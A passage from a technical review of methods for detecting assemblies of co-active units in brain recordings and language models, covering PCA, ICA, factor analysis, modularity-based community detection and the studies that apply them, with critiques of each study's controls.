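The Marchenko–Pastur limits can't distinguish a co-active group from a rhythm that affects every neuron. Pompili, Todorova and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and "reader" neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics*, addressed this in recordings from the prefrontal cortex and amygdala of four sleeping rats by shuffling which neuron had fired each spike. This kept the overall rises and falls in activity but scrambled which neurons fired together, and they found virtually no groups in the shuffled data. They also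 looked for groups separately in two halves of the original data, and 99 percent of the groups in the two halves were significantly correlated.

They then tested whether other neurons respond to an assembly as a group. In 347 cases, a neuron in the amygdala tended to fire 10 to 30 milliseconds after a prefrontal assembly became active. These responses were stronger than the sum of the responses to individual members. Two spikes within about 25 milliseconds of each other also had more effect when they came from different members than when they came from the same member. These results are better evidence that the groups matter than correlations among their members alone, although the researchers did not switch any assembly off.

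### Factor analysis and the participation ratio

PCA does not distinguish variation that neurons share from variation that belongs to one neuron. Factor analysis does. It models activity as a few shared factors $f$ plus private noise $\varepsilon$ for each neuron:

$$x = \Lambda f + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{cov}(x) = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top} + \Psi$$

Here $\Lambda$ contains the weight of each neuron on each factor, and $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of private variances. Suppose three neurons each have a variance of 2 and pairwise covariances of 1, while a fourth has a variance of 10 and does not covary with them. PCA on the covariances puts the fourth neuron first, with an eigenvalue of 10, and the group second, with an eigenvalue of 4. Factor analysis finds a single factor shared by the first three neurons and treats all of the fourth neuron's variance as private. Standardising the activity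 first reduces this difference between the methods. With more than one factor, many rotations fit the data equally well, so factor analysis also needs a further step to show which neurons belong together.

The participation ratio instead summarises the eigenvalues as an effective number of dimensions:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5 dimensions, and three equal eigenvalues give 3. The ratio is poor at detecting small groups. It is 100 for 100 independent neurons and only falls to 96.5 if ten of them correlate at 0.2, although PCA finds that group easily. The ratio also depends on the length of the recording. With only 100 bins, chance correlations lower it to about 50 for 100 independent neurons.

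### Testing the methods on planted assemblies

Nobody knows the true assemblies in a brain recording, so Mölter and colleagues simulated recordings with known assemblies. In the standard simulation, 469 neurons fired at random for an hour. Ten assemblies, averaging 16 neurons each, became active about once every 100 seconds, with their members firing at six times their usual rate for half a second. They then converted the spikes into a slow calcium signal and tested eight variants of assembly detection.

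Four variants start with PCA. Two of them then use ICA, and two use Promax, a rotation that concentrates each component's weights on few neurons and doesn't require components to be at right angles. To decide how many components to keep, the variants marked MP use the Marchenko–Pastur limit and those marked CS use circular shifts. A circular shift moves one neuron's whole recording in time by a random amount and wraps the end round to the start. This disrupts the relative timing between neurons but keeps each neuron's own slow signal. The other four variants work with patterns of activity across the population.

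| Variant | Approach | Arrays of 217 to 919 simulated neurons | Assemblies found in zebrafish |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA-CS | PCA, ICA, circular shifts | Correct number, good match | 5 |
| ICA-MP | PCA, ICA, Marchenko–Pastur limit and an extra test | Correct number, good match | 2 |
| Promax-CS | PCA, Promax, circular shifts | Good match, slightly too few in large arrays | 5 |
| Promax-MP | PCA, Promax, Marchenko–Pastur limit | More false assemblies as arrays grew | 16 |
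| SGC | Links similar moments in a graph and divides it into communities | Correct number, good match | 8 |
| CORE | Clusters similar moments of high activity | Correct number, good match | 1 |
| SVD | Decomposes a table of similarities between moments | Correct number, poor match | 5 |
| FIM-X | Searches for sets of neurons that are often active together | More false assemblies as arrays grew | 27 |

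All eight methods did worse when assemblies overlapped more. SGC and the two ICA variants also did badly with very small assemblies, and they found nothing when the firing rate of active members less than doubled.

Promax-MP failed because the Marchenko–Pastur limit is valid only for independent bins. In the standard simulation, with 7,200 bins, the limit is 1.58. But the calcium signal takes a second to fall by half, so neighbouring half-second bins correlate at about 0.71. This makes chance correlations between neurons about as large as they would be with 2,400 independent bins, for which the limit would be 2.08. Eigenvalues between 1.58 and 2.08 can therefore come from unrelated neurons. ICA-MP avoided most of these errors by discarding components whose weights looked like a bell curve, with no neuron having an unusually large weight.

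Mölter and colleagues also tested the methods on a real recording of 160 neurons in the optic tectum, a visual area, of a larval zebrafish. They showed the fish spots at 11 positions, 20 times each, and used the average responses as a reference. Three of the spots produced weak, overlapping responses, so they expected between 8 and 11 assemblies. SGC found eight and matched the reference best, although it took between ten and a thousand times as long to run as the others. ICA-MP found only two, despite doing very well on the simulations, so a method that recovers planted assemblies may still miss real ones.

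### Functional networks in language models

Brain-imaging researchers use ICA to divide scans into functional networks, sets of regions that become active together. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, used ICA to look for such networks in three language models. They analysed the vector that each layer's block of ordinary units adds to the residual stream. GPT-2, the smallest of the three models, has 12 layers that each add 768 numbers, so its data matrix has 9,216 rows. Each row records one output unit, which is a weighted sum of the ordinary units in its layer.

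The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on several tasks, divided its activity into ten networks and masked (switched off) their units. Before masking, the model sorted news articles by topic with an accuracy of 0.861. Masking one network of 36 units lowered this to 0.575. Two other networks had 15 units each, but masking one lowered accuracy to 0.675 and masking the other lowered it only to 0.848, so the drop did not depend on the number of units alone.

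Masking all ten networks, which together contained less than 2 percent of the units, lowered accuracy to 0.556. As a control, Liu and colleagues masked a random 15 percent of the units, or about 1,380, and accuracy stayed at 0.849. In a task of judging whether a text was positive or negative, masking the networks lowered accuracy from 0.916 to 0.544, while masking random units lowered it only to 0.908.

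The sizes of the ten networks in the news task add up to 366, or 4 percent of all units. If together they cover less than 2 percent, they must share many members. Several of the large drops could then come from the same few units.

The two larger models answered in text, and masking ten networks lowered their scores to almost zero on most tasks. Guessing among four news topics would score about 0.25, so a score near zero means the models stopped giving usable answers, which is evidence of general damage rather than the loss of a particular skill. The random control was run only on GPT-2.

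The researchers also did the reverse, keeping only the units in the networks and masking the rest. On the news task, GPT-2 reached an accuracy of 0.685 with 86 units from ten networks and 0.860 with 1,281 units from 256 networks. They concluded that about 10 percent of the units are enough. This is roughly right for some tasks, but GPT-2 needed 34 percent of its units to match its original accuracy on a task about whether a sentence answers a question. The attention heads also remained active throughout.

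One of the tests with the larger models is uninformative. Both models scored 0.6913 at judging whether sentences were grammatical with every kept set of 64 or more networks. They would get identical scores if each gave the same answer to every sentence.

Finding the same networks again also proved difficult. Liu and colleagues made ten template networks from one set of texts and looked for them in individual texts. They counted two networks as similar if the shared units made up more than 20 percent of all the units in either, so two networks of 30 units would need to share only 11. GPT-2 produced many matches, but ChatGLM3, with 6 billion parameters, produced only 19 across all ten templates and four kinds of text. They suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely and need more components. Short texts are another likely cause. For 9,216 units and a text of 300 tokens, the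 Marchenko–Pastur limit is about 43, so chance correlations alone can produce eigenvalues of about that size. The researchers chose the number of networks in advance. Circular shifts would be a safer way to choose it than the Marchenko–Pastur limit, because neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

### Would equally active units do the same?

The random control shows that the networks contain unusually important units, but not that those units matter as a group, because most randomly chosen units are less active than the ones ICA selects. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the weights stay on the scale of the original activity. A unit whose activity varies ten times as much as usual therefore tends to have weights ten times as large, and is more likely to pass the threshold for membership. Masking that unit removes as much variance from the residual stream as masking 100 ordinary output units.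 Masking a small set of very active units could therefore do more damage than masking 1,380 random ones, even if the active units were unrelated to one another.

A better control would mask many random sets with the same number of units in each layer and the same spread of activity as the network. If masking those sets did as much damage, the network would be little more than a list of active units.

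A second paper from the same group, *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025), hints at what such a control might find. Liu, Ning and colleagues used ICA to choose which units to keep when shrinking a model. They first standardised each unit's activity, which removes the problem of scale. Within each layer, they extracted 128 networks from every batch of 40 texts, pooled the units in those networks across all batches, and removed the rest.

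FLAP, one of the comparison methods, scores each unit by how much its own activity fluctuates, without taking groups of units into account. The table shows perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Neither method used a correction that FLAP normally applies.

| Model | Units removed | ICA networks | FLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 20% | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 30% | 26.0 | 24.8 |
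| LLaMA2-7B | 20% | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 30% | 29.0 | 29.5 |

Before pruning, both models had a perplexity of between 11 and 12. Other methods did much worse, with one reaching 27 to 29 at 20 percent pruning, so the choice of units matters. But choosing units by group had almost no advantage over choosing them by how much each one fluctuates. The two methods differ in other ways, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that much of the damage from masking ICA networks could come from how active their members are individually.

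### Fingerprints and decoupled modules

Functional networks can be useful even if the model does not depend on them as groups. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) use them to check whether one language model was built from another. They give both models the same ten texts, record the output of transformer layers, and extract 64 networks from each model separately. They average the activity of each network's members at every token. They then compute the rank correlation between every network in one model and every network in the other, and average each pair's correlations over the texts. The fingerprint score is the largest of these 4,096 averages.

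Taking the largest of so many correlations raises the score, so even unrelated models scored between 0.17 and 0.38. LLaMA2-7B and its chat version scored 0.95 against each other. Llemma, which was built from LLaMA2 by training on 700 billion more tokens, still scored 0.83 against the chat version. Shuffling the order of a model's units barely changed the score, as expected, because the method ignores their order.

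Scores in the middle of the scale are harder to interpret. Solar-10.7B, whose developers added layers to Mistral-7B and reused its weights, scored 0.574 against Mistral, while two generations of Qwen models scored 0.575 against each other. Such scores suggest that two models are related but can't show whether one contains the other's weights. Liu and colleagues did not mask any units in this work, so the fingerprints are evidence that related models have similar patterns of activity, but they don't show whether the models depend on these networks.

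Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, took a different approach that does not use ICA. They recorded the ordinary units in every layer of three Qwen2.5 models and averaged the size of each unit's activity over each text. After standardising these averages, they sorted units and texts into modules at the same time, with each unit and each text in exactly one module. If module $k$ contains the units $U_k$ and the texts $S_k$, the method tries to maximise

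$$L = \xi \times \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

where $\xi$ is the average activity of units on texts in their own module and $K$ is the number of modules. The second factor penalises very small modules. Two modules of 100 units and 100 texts each give it a value of 10,000. If one module had 190 of each and the other had 10, the value would be about 199. The algorithm moves one unit at a time to its best module, does the same with the texts, and repeats until nothing moves.

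Units in the finished modules were much more active on their own module's texts than on others. The method optimises for this difference, so it is weak evidence that the model itself has separate modules. A more informative test used 1,400 texts that the researchers had set aside, covering seven kinds of text such as coding, translation and creative writing. A simple classifier identified each text's kind using only the average activity of each module. With 15 modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, it was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for groups from k-means, a standard clustering method. With five modules, the figures were 60 and 51 percent.

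Guessing would be right about 14 percent of the time, which is too low a baseline because averages over random groups of units would also carry some information about the text. Yu and colleagues compared their modules only with groups from other clustering methods. They also did not mask any modules, so it is unknown whether switching off a "programming" module would harm programming more than translation.

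## Turning correlations into a graph and dividing it into communities

Brain-imaging researchers often look for groups by treating the correlation matrix as a graph, a set of nodes joined by links of different strengths. They then divide the graph into communities, groups of nodes with stronger links to one another than to the rest. Each unit normally belongs to exactly one community, whereas ICA's groups can overlap because ICA gives every unit a weight in every component.

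### Building the graph

A node can be a neuron, a brain region, an artificial unit or an attention head. The weight of the link between two nodes is the correlation between their activities. Neuroscientists call these links functional connectivity, because they show which nodes vary together, whether or not the nodes are physically connected. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring, which brain-imaging researchers estimate by tracing bundles of nerve fibres in scans.

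Many community-finding methods only accept positive weights, so researchers must decide how to handle negative correlations. The simplest choice is to set them to zero. *The Importance of Being Negative* (2016) describes a harsher version, which sets every weight below a threshold to zero and every weight above it to one. Other researchers take absolute values, which groups together two units that always move in opposite directions. This makes sense in an artificial network if the aim is to find units that carry the same information, because the next layer can reverse a unit's sign with a negative weight.

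### The modularity score

To choose between possible divisions, researchers usually maximise the modularity score:

$$Q(\gamma) = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{c}\;\sum_{i,j\,\in\,c}\left(W_{ij} - \gamma E_{ij}\right), \qquad E_{ij} = \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between nodes $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the sum of node $i$'s link weights, and $2m$ is the sum of all the $k_i$. The sums cover every pair of nodes in the same community, $c$. $E_{ij}$ is the weight expected between $i$ and $j$ if each node's total weight stayed the same but was distributed at random. Putting two nodes in the same community therefore raises $Q$ if their link is stronger than expected by chance. The resolution parameter $\gamma$ is usually 1, and raising it favours smaller communities.

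Suppose six units form two triples, with a similarity of 0.8 inside each triple and 0.1 between them. Each unit has two links of 0.8 and three of 0.1, so its total link weight $k_i$ is 1.9, and the sum over all units, $2m$, is 11.4. The expected weight of every pair is 1.9²/11.4, or about 0.32, so links inside a triple are stronger than expected and links between triples are weaker. If each triple is a community, links inside communities make up 9.6/11.4 = 0.84 of the total weight. The share expected by chance is 0.5, so the score is 0.84 − 0.5 = 0.34.

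For other values of $\gamma$, the division into two triples scores 0.84 − 0.5$\gamma$. It remains the best division for $\gamma$ between about 0.32 and 2.5. At lower values, the best division puts all six units in one community, and at higher values it puts each unit in its own.

$Q$ does not depend on the overall strength of the correlations. Similarities of 0.08 and 0.01 would also give a $Q$ of 0.34, so a network whose units barely vary together can still have a high $Q$.

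There are 203 ways to divide six units into communities, few enough for a computer to try them all. Larger graphs have too many possible divisions, so researchers usually use the Louvain algorithm. It starts with every node in its own community and moves one node at a time to the neighbouring community where the move raises $Q$ the most. When no move raises $Q$, it merges each community into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph. The result can depend on the order of the moves, so researchers often run the algorithm several times.

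In *Weight-conserving characterization of complex functional brain networks*, Rubinov and Sporns (2011) extended $Q$ to graphs with negative links. They argue that positive links should count for more, because a positive correlation shows which nodes belong together, while a negative one only shows which belong apart. They calculate a separate score for the negative links and multiply it by those links' share of the total weight. Changing one link between the two triples from 0.1 to −0.1 then adds a term of only about 0.009, whereas without this factor a single tiny negative link between communities would add 0.5 to $Q$. The brain-imaging study *Dynamic reconfiguration of human brain networks during learning* (2010) combined the Louvain algorithm with a signed version of $Q$.

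### Why maximising Q always finds something

An algorithm that maximises $Q$ will always return a division, because every graph has one with the highest $Q$. With $\gamma = 1$, putting all the nodes in one community gives $Q = 0$, so the maximum can't be below 0, and chance differences between links usually make it higher.

For example, suppose six unrelated units have six chance correlations of 0.1 that form a ring, and the other nine correlations are slightly negative. After a researcher sets the negative ones to zero, cutting the ring into two groups of three neighbouring units gives $Q$ = 4/6 − 1/2 = 0.17, half the score of the two real triples. *Statistical physics of linear and bilinear inference problems* (2016) notes that algorithms can also find divisions with high modularity in purely random graphs.

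The null model in the formula doesn't solve this problem, because $E_{ij}$ gives the average weight of one pair in a random graph, while the algorithm searches a huge number of divisions for the one with the highest $Q$. Researchers therefore also run the whole procedure on null data and compare the maximum values of $Q$. One way to make null data is to randomise the timing of each node's activity. Another is to swap the ends of two links, so that A–B and C–D become A–D and C–B, which keeps each node's number of links. Swapping imitates chance correlations poorly, because the correlations in a real matrix must be consistent with one another and swapped ones need not be. According to *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020), using different null models inside $Q$ also generally leads to different communities.

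The size of the communities found by maximising modularity also depends on the size of the graph. Suppose a graph contains ten copies of the six-unit network, with no links between copies. The total weight is ten times larger, so the expected weight of a pair falls from 0.32 to 0.032. The links of 0.1 between triples are now stronger than expected, so maximising $Q$ merges the two triples in every copy, even though the links within each copy are unchanged. Separating the triples again requires a $\gamma$ above 3.2.

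Researchers often try a range of $\gamma$ values for this reason. This helps when all the communities are of similar size, but *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (2011) tested graphs with planted communities and found that often no value of $\gamma$ recovered them.

### Two groups in monkey prefrontal cortex

Kiani, Cueva and colleagues (2015), in *Natural Grouping of Neural Responses Reveals Spatially Segregated Clusters in Prearcuate Cortex*, used correlations to look for boundaries in a part of the prefrontal cortex with no known map. They placed a 96-electrode grid on a 4 by 4 millimetre patch in each of three monkeys. The monkeys watched moving dots and reported the dots' direction with an eye movement. Each session yielded 100 to 250 recordings of single neurons or small clusters of neurons that the researchers could not separate.

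The researchers counted spikes in 30-millisecond bins over the whole session and defined the dissimilarity of two neurons as 1 − $r$, which runs from 0 to 2. They then drew a map on which similar neurons lie close together and divided the neurons into two groups with k-means, rather than using the modularity score. K-means always returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, so they also tested whether the data formed two clusters rather than one. The result was significant in 14 of 25 sessions, and the other 11 showed the same tendency.

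The better evidence came from the neurons' positions, which the analysis had not used. Neurons in the same group tended to sit in the same part of the grid, and the boundary between the groups moved little between sessions. One group was nearer a fold called the arcuate sulcus, and in two of the three monkeys it lay along the fold. Across all three, this group predicted the monkeys' choices and reaction times better than the other group did.

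Kiani and colleagues then split the activity into average responses and trial-to-trial fluctuations, as researchers do for signal and noise correlations. The fluctuations reproduced the groups well, but the average responses reproduced them poorly. The groups also appeared in the pauses between trials. When the monkeys did a different task, the average dissimilarities between electrodes correlated at 0.73, 0.54 and 0.62 with those from the first task.

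Activity in a deterministic network varies only with the input, and in the monkeys this input-driven variation was the less useful part of the signal. There is usually no spatial map to check the groups against, but some networks have other known structure that can be used instead.

### When units share an input

Kiani and colleagues suspect that their groups reflect local connections rather than shared inputs, because the pattern persisted across tasks and appeared in both slow and fast fluctuations. But they acknowledge that correlations alone can't show how neurons are connected. Shared input is a severe problem in transformers because every attention head in a layer reads from the same residual stream.

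A common remedy is partial correlation, which removes whatever a third signal $z$ can predict:

$$r_{ij\cdot z} = \frac{r_{ij} - r_{iz}r_{jz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{iz}^2)(1-r_{jz}^2)}}$$

If two units each correlate at 0.8 with a shared signal $z$ and at 0.64 with each other, their partial correlation controlling for $z$ is zero, so $z$ is enough to explain their correlation.

Partial correlation can also make independent units appear related. Suppose A and B are independent with equal variances, and a later unit computes C = A + B. A and B each correlate at 0.71 with C, but their partial correlation given C is −1, because once C is known, a higher A means a lower B. Controlling for every other unit in an artificial network will often mean controlling for units like C.

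Brain-imaging researchers often use the average activity of the whole brain as $z$, a method called global-signal regression. This pushes some correlations below zero, because the activity that remains must cancel out across the brain. In the network of two triples, removing the average lowers the correlation inside a triple from 0.8 to 0.61 and the correlation between triples from 0.1 to −0.74. Setting negative values to zero then raises $Q$ from 0.34 to 0.5, so the communities look cleaner only because of how the data were processed.

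### Redundant units in BERT

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues grouped language model units by correlation as early as 2020, in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*. They recorded unit activations in two early models, BERT and XLNet, on about 44,000 tokens. Each model had 768 units in each of 13 layers, or 9,984 in total. They defined the distance between two units as 1 − |$r$|, where $r$ is the correlation between them. Starting with each unit in its own cluster, they repeatedly merged the two clusters with the smallest average distance until that distance reached a threshold.

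They then kept one random unit from each cluster and trained simple classifiers on these units for tasks such as labelling parts of speech. With a threshold of 0.7, they could discard 85 percent of BERT's units and 92 percent of XLNet's without losing accuracy.

Dalvi and colleagues called the discarded units redundant, but a threshold of 0.7 allows clusters to merge when the average absolute correlation between their members is only 0.3. Two units with that correlation share 9 percent of their variance. The result may reflect how few units the classifiers need more than redundancy among the units. Comparing each reduced set with an equally large random sample of units would help settle this. The researchers removed units only from the classifiers' input, so the models ran intact.

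With a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95 percent of clusters contained units from the same layer or neighbouring layers. This is partly because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it.

The treatment of negative correlations can easily change a result. NeuroX, a software toolkit that includes this method, has two functions that should give identical results according to its documentation, but one calculates the distance between units as 1 − |$r$| by default and the other uses 1 − $r$. Two units with a correlation of −0.9 are 0.1 apart in the first and 1.9 apart in the second.

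### Attention heads as brain regions

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, applied the full brain-imaging procedure to language models, with attention heads in place of brain regions. They measured both kinds of connectivity. For structural connectivity, they used the model's weights to estimate how strongly an earlier head A can affect a later head B. A head sets its weight for each earlier position by comparing a query with a key, and the information it brings over is called the values. Head A can change any of these three. For queries, the strength is

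$$SC_Q(A \to B) = \left\lVert W_{OV}^{A}\, W_{QK}^{B} \right\rVert_F$$

The matrix $W_{OV}^A$ turns what head A reads into what it adds to the residual stream, and $W_{QK}^B$ compares queries with keys in head B. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is large when A writes strongly in directions that B reads. Li and colleagues computed similar scores for keys and values and added all three.

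To measure functional connectivity, they recorded the length of the vector that each head added to the residual stream at every token of ordinary text, and correlated these lengths between heads. Their main version used partial correlations to control for the length of the residual stream vector. Because this length is not the average of the heads' signals, controlling for it does not force correlations below zero in the way that global-signal regression does. They still set negative correlations to zero before running the Louvain algorithm.

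Li and colleagues tried 16 values of $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 2 and say they kept the division with the largest $Q(\gamma)$. Taken literally, this rule would always give $\gamma$ = 0.5, because lowering $\gamma$ raises the score of every division. At $\gamma$ = 0.5, even a single community containing every head has a score of 0.5. They report a $Q$ of 0.176 for GPT-2, which is below that, so they presumably compared the divisions at the usual $\gamma$ of 1.

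The researchers' first test used a known feature of Llama-3.1-8B. The model has 1,024 attention heads in 32 layers, and within each layer, groups of four heads share the weights that produce keys and values. Before collecting data, they predicted that heads in the same group would behave alike. The average size of the partial correlation was 0.360 for heads in the same group and 0.176 for heads in the same layer but different groups.

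The communities also partly matched the groups. Li and colleagues measured purity, the average fraction of a group's heads that fell in the same community, and found 0.795, compared with 0.685 when they shuffled heads within each layer. In a group of four, that is an average of about 3.2 heads in the same community instead of 2.7. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the high baseline shows that most heads in a layer belong to the same few communities regardless of group.

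The other test used GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads. Earlier researchers had found a circuit of 26 heads, with seven roles, that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They had identified the roles by changing activity inside the model, so Li and colleagues could check whether correlations over unrelated text would group the heads in the same way. Li and colleagues measured agreement with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if a head's community gives no information about its role and 1 if the communities match the roles exactly.

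| | Plain correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, trained GPT-2 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Mutual information, random weights | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Purity, trained GPT-2 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Purity, random weights | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The random-weight network is too easy a baseline to beat. When the researchers kept GPT-2's communities and shuffled the roles among the 26 heads, mutual information averaged about 0.17 and purity about 0.66. Compared with this shuffled baseline, the communities recover part of the circuit. A purity of 0.85 means 22 of the 26 heads were in the main community for their role, compared with about 17 by chance.

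Depth could explain some of this. Heads with the same role in this circuit are mostly in the same or nearby layers, and heads in the same layer correlate strongly because they share an input. Removing the length of the residual stream doesn't eliminate that shared input, because length is only one property of the 768-number vector the heads read. A stricter null model would shuffle roles only among heads at similar depths.

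In GPT-2, structural connectivity (the wiring) and functional connectivity (the correlations) were almost unrelated across all pairs of heads in different layers, with a correlation of −0.03. Within the middle third of the layers, and also within the last third, the correlation was 0.20. The overall figure includes pairs from different thirds, so differences between shallow and deep layers can hide agreement within each third. Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 but was trained differently. Its agreement was strongest in the early layers, at 0.40, and there was none overall. In Llama-3.1-8B, agreement fell from 0.17 in the early layers to 0.01 in the late ones.

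Li and colleagues acknowledge that their wiring measure shows which heads could communicate, not which ones do on a given text, and that their correlations don't show causes. The graph also leaves out the blocks of ordinary units. So far, they have recovered structure that other researchers already knew about. They did not switch off any of the communities they found.

### Predicting performance from the graph

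Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, tested whether the whole graph, without being divided into communities, predicts how well a model performs. Their nodes were the individual numbers in a layer's output vector. They correlated these numbers over the tokens of each of about 10,000 texts, then trained a simple network or a linear formula to predict the model's perplexity on each text from its correlations.

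On new texts, the correlations explained 85 to 91 percent of the variation in perplexity for three small models, compared with 39 to 43 percent for a similar probe on activity. The strongest 1 percent of links alone explained more than 60 percent.

The probe trained on correlations had more data per text than the one trained on activities, because a layer of 768 units has 768 activities but 294,528 different correlations. The texts ranged from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and chance correlations are about twice as large in the shortest texts as in the longest. A probe could use the size of the correlations to estimate a text's length, which is related to perplexity because models predict better when they have more context. Using texts of equal length would rule this out.

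Zheng and colleagues also looked for hubs, the units with the strongest links overall. In two Qwen2.5 models, nearly 40 of the top 50 hubs were the same for every text. They then tested five Qwen2.5 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, after setting 1 percent of the units in a middle layer to zero. Accuracy fell by 45 to 70 percent when those units were the biggest hubs, compared with less than 1 percent when they were chosen at random. Switching off the hubs also lowered accuracy more than switching off the most active units did.

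This is a better control than those in most studies of correlated units, because it separates how well connected a unit is from how active it is. It shows that hubs are important, but not that the model depends on the links between them. Zheng and colleagues did not examine modularity.

### Switching off whole communities

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) built a graph of GPT-2's heads from the weights alone and tested one of its communities directly. Wang calculated the strength of each link much as Li and colleagues calculated wiring strength, but divided the result by the magnitudes of the two heads' matrices. Without this step, doubling everything a head writes would double the strength of its links to all later heads, even though the directions it writes in stay the same. Wang then kept only the links that were unusually strong for their type and for the number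 of layers between the heads.

The Louvain algorithm found five communities, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five of GPT-2's induction heads, which let the model continue a sequence it has already seen. To measure this ability, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by a copy of them and recorded how much better it predicted the copy.

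Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7 percent of the improvement, compared with a median of 1.9 percent for random sets of 30 heads from the same layers. Fixing the outputs of only the five induction heads removed 60.8 percent, so the other 25 heads seem to matter too. But the random sets would usually contain only about one induction head each, and Wang did not test the five induction heads plus 25 random ones. Wang also did not switch off the other four communities, whose functions were unknown.

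Wang also found better agreement between wiring and correlation for single units. Wang counted two units as wired if the cosine similarity between one's write direction and the other's read direction was at least 0.5 in absolute value, far above chance. Wired pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Li and colleagues may have found so little agreement for heads partly because the length of a head's output doesn't capture its direction.

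In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) kept the graph and the communities but replaced correlation with a measure of influence. For each of about ten million prompts, they used gradients to find the five units in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B that most affected the predicted next token. They linked two units if both were selected for the same prompt much more often than chance predicts. For example, two units that are each selected for 1 percent of prompts should coincide about 1,000 times by chance, and would need to do so about 1,250 times to be linked.

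The researchers divided the graph at six resolutions to find groups of different sizes, then pooled the results. They tested the communities on new prompts. A community passed if switching it off clearly changed the prediction, but keeping it and switching off nearly everything else in the same blocks of ordinary units did not. At least one community passed in at least one layer on 10.3 percent of prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline.

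One community of six units in six layers makes the model favour words that start with a vowel after "an". Switching off all six usually changed the prediction a great deal, while switching off six random units had almost no effect. On prompts where the community had passed the test, the researchers kept only these six units and four others that rank among the most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. They then removed the six one at a time. No single removal made much difference, so lesioning units individually would have missed the community.

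## Grouping units by shared inputs, shared outputs or shared tasks

Two units can respond to inputs in the same way and still have different effects on a network's output. Correlations measure only how similar the responses are, so other definitions of similarity can produce different clusters from the same network.

Suppose a network has two independent inputs, four units and two outputs. Units A and B both copy input 1, and units C and D both copy input 2. Output 1 is A + C, and output 2 is B + D. Grouping the units by the input that drives them puts A with B and C with D, while grouping them by the output they affect puts A with C and B with D.

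### Four measures of similarity

*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) uses two "upstream" measures, which compare what drives two units, and two "downstream" measures, which compare what the units affect. In the formulas below, $h_i$ is the activity of unit $i$, $x_d$ is one number in the input (such as the brightness of a pixel), $y_o$ is one of the network's outputs, and $L$ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Angle brackets mean an average over many inputs.

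The upstream measures are activity covariance and input sensitivity:

$$S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} = \left|\left\langle (h_i-\bar{h}_i)(h_j-\bar{h}_j)\right\rangle\right|, \qquad S^{\text{in}}_{ij} = \left|\left\langle \sum_d \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_d}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_d}\right\rangle\right|$$

Input sensitivity is high when small changes to the same pixels affect both units. The downstream measures are output sensitivity and the loss Hessian:

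$$S^{\text{out}}_{ij} = \left|\left\langle \sum_o \frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j}\right\rangle\right|, \qquad S^{\text{hess}}_{ij} = \left|\left\langle \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right\rangle\right|$$

Output sensitivity is high for two units when small changes to either one affect the same outputs. The Hessian measures whether the effect of one unit on the error depends on the activity of the other. It uses derivatives with respect to activities, whereas machine-learning researchers usually study Hessians with respect to weights.

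The table shows all four measures for the small network, if both inputs have a variance of 1 and the loss is half the squared error:

| Pair | Covariance | Input sensitivity | Output sensitivity | Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (same input) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C (same output) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and D (neither) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Measures of the same type can also give different results. If the two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the covariance of A and C would rise to 0.9, but their input sensitivity would still be 0. Covariance therefore depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. If the loss ignored output 2, the Hessian for B and D would fall from 1 to 0, but their output sensitivity would still be 1.

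Lange and colleagues also calculated a normalised version of each measure by dividing $S_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{S_{ii}S_{jj}}$, which turns covariance into the absolute value of the correlation. This gave them eight similarity measures in total.

### Clusters in 249 small networks

The researchers trained 270 networks to recognise handwritten digits and kept the 249 that were right at least 80 percent of the time. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units. The networks differed in the strength of the penalty on large weights and the amount of dropout used in training. For comparison, the researchers analysed 500 untrained networks. Within each layer, they looked for the division of units into groups with the highest modularity score, $Q$.

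Upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which units belonged together, and so did downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two types. The researchers had expected all the measures to give similar results.

The untrained networks showed the same disagreement. Their units' incoming and outgoing weights are independent random numbers, so there is no reason to expect upstream and downstream clusters to match. Training could have made them match more closely, for example by connecting all the units that detect loops to the same outputs, but it reduced the disagreement only slightly.

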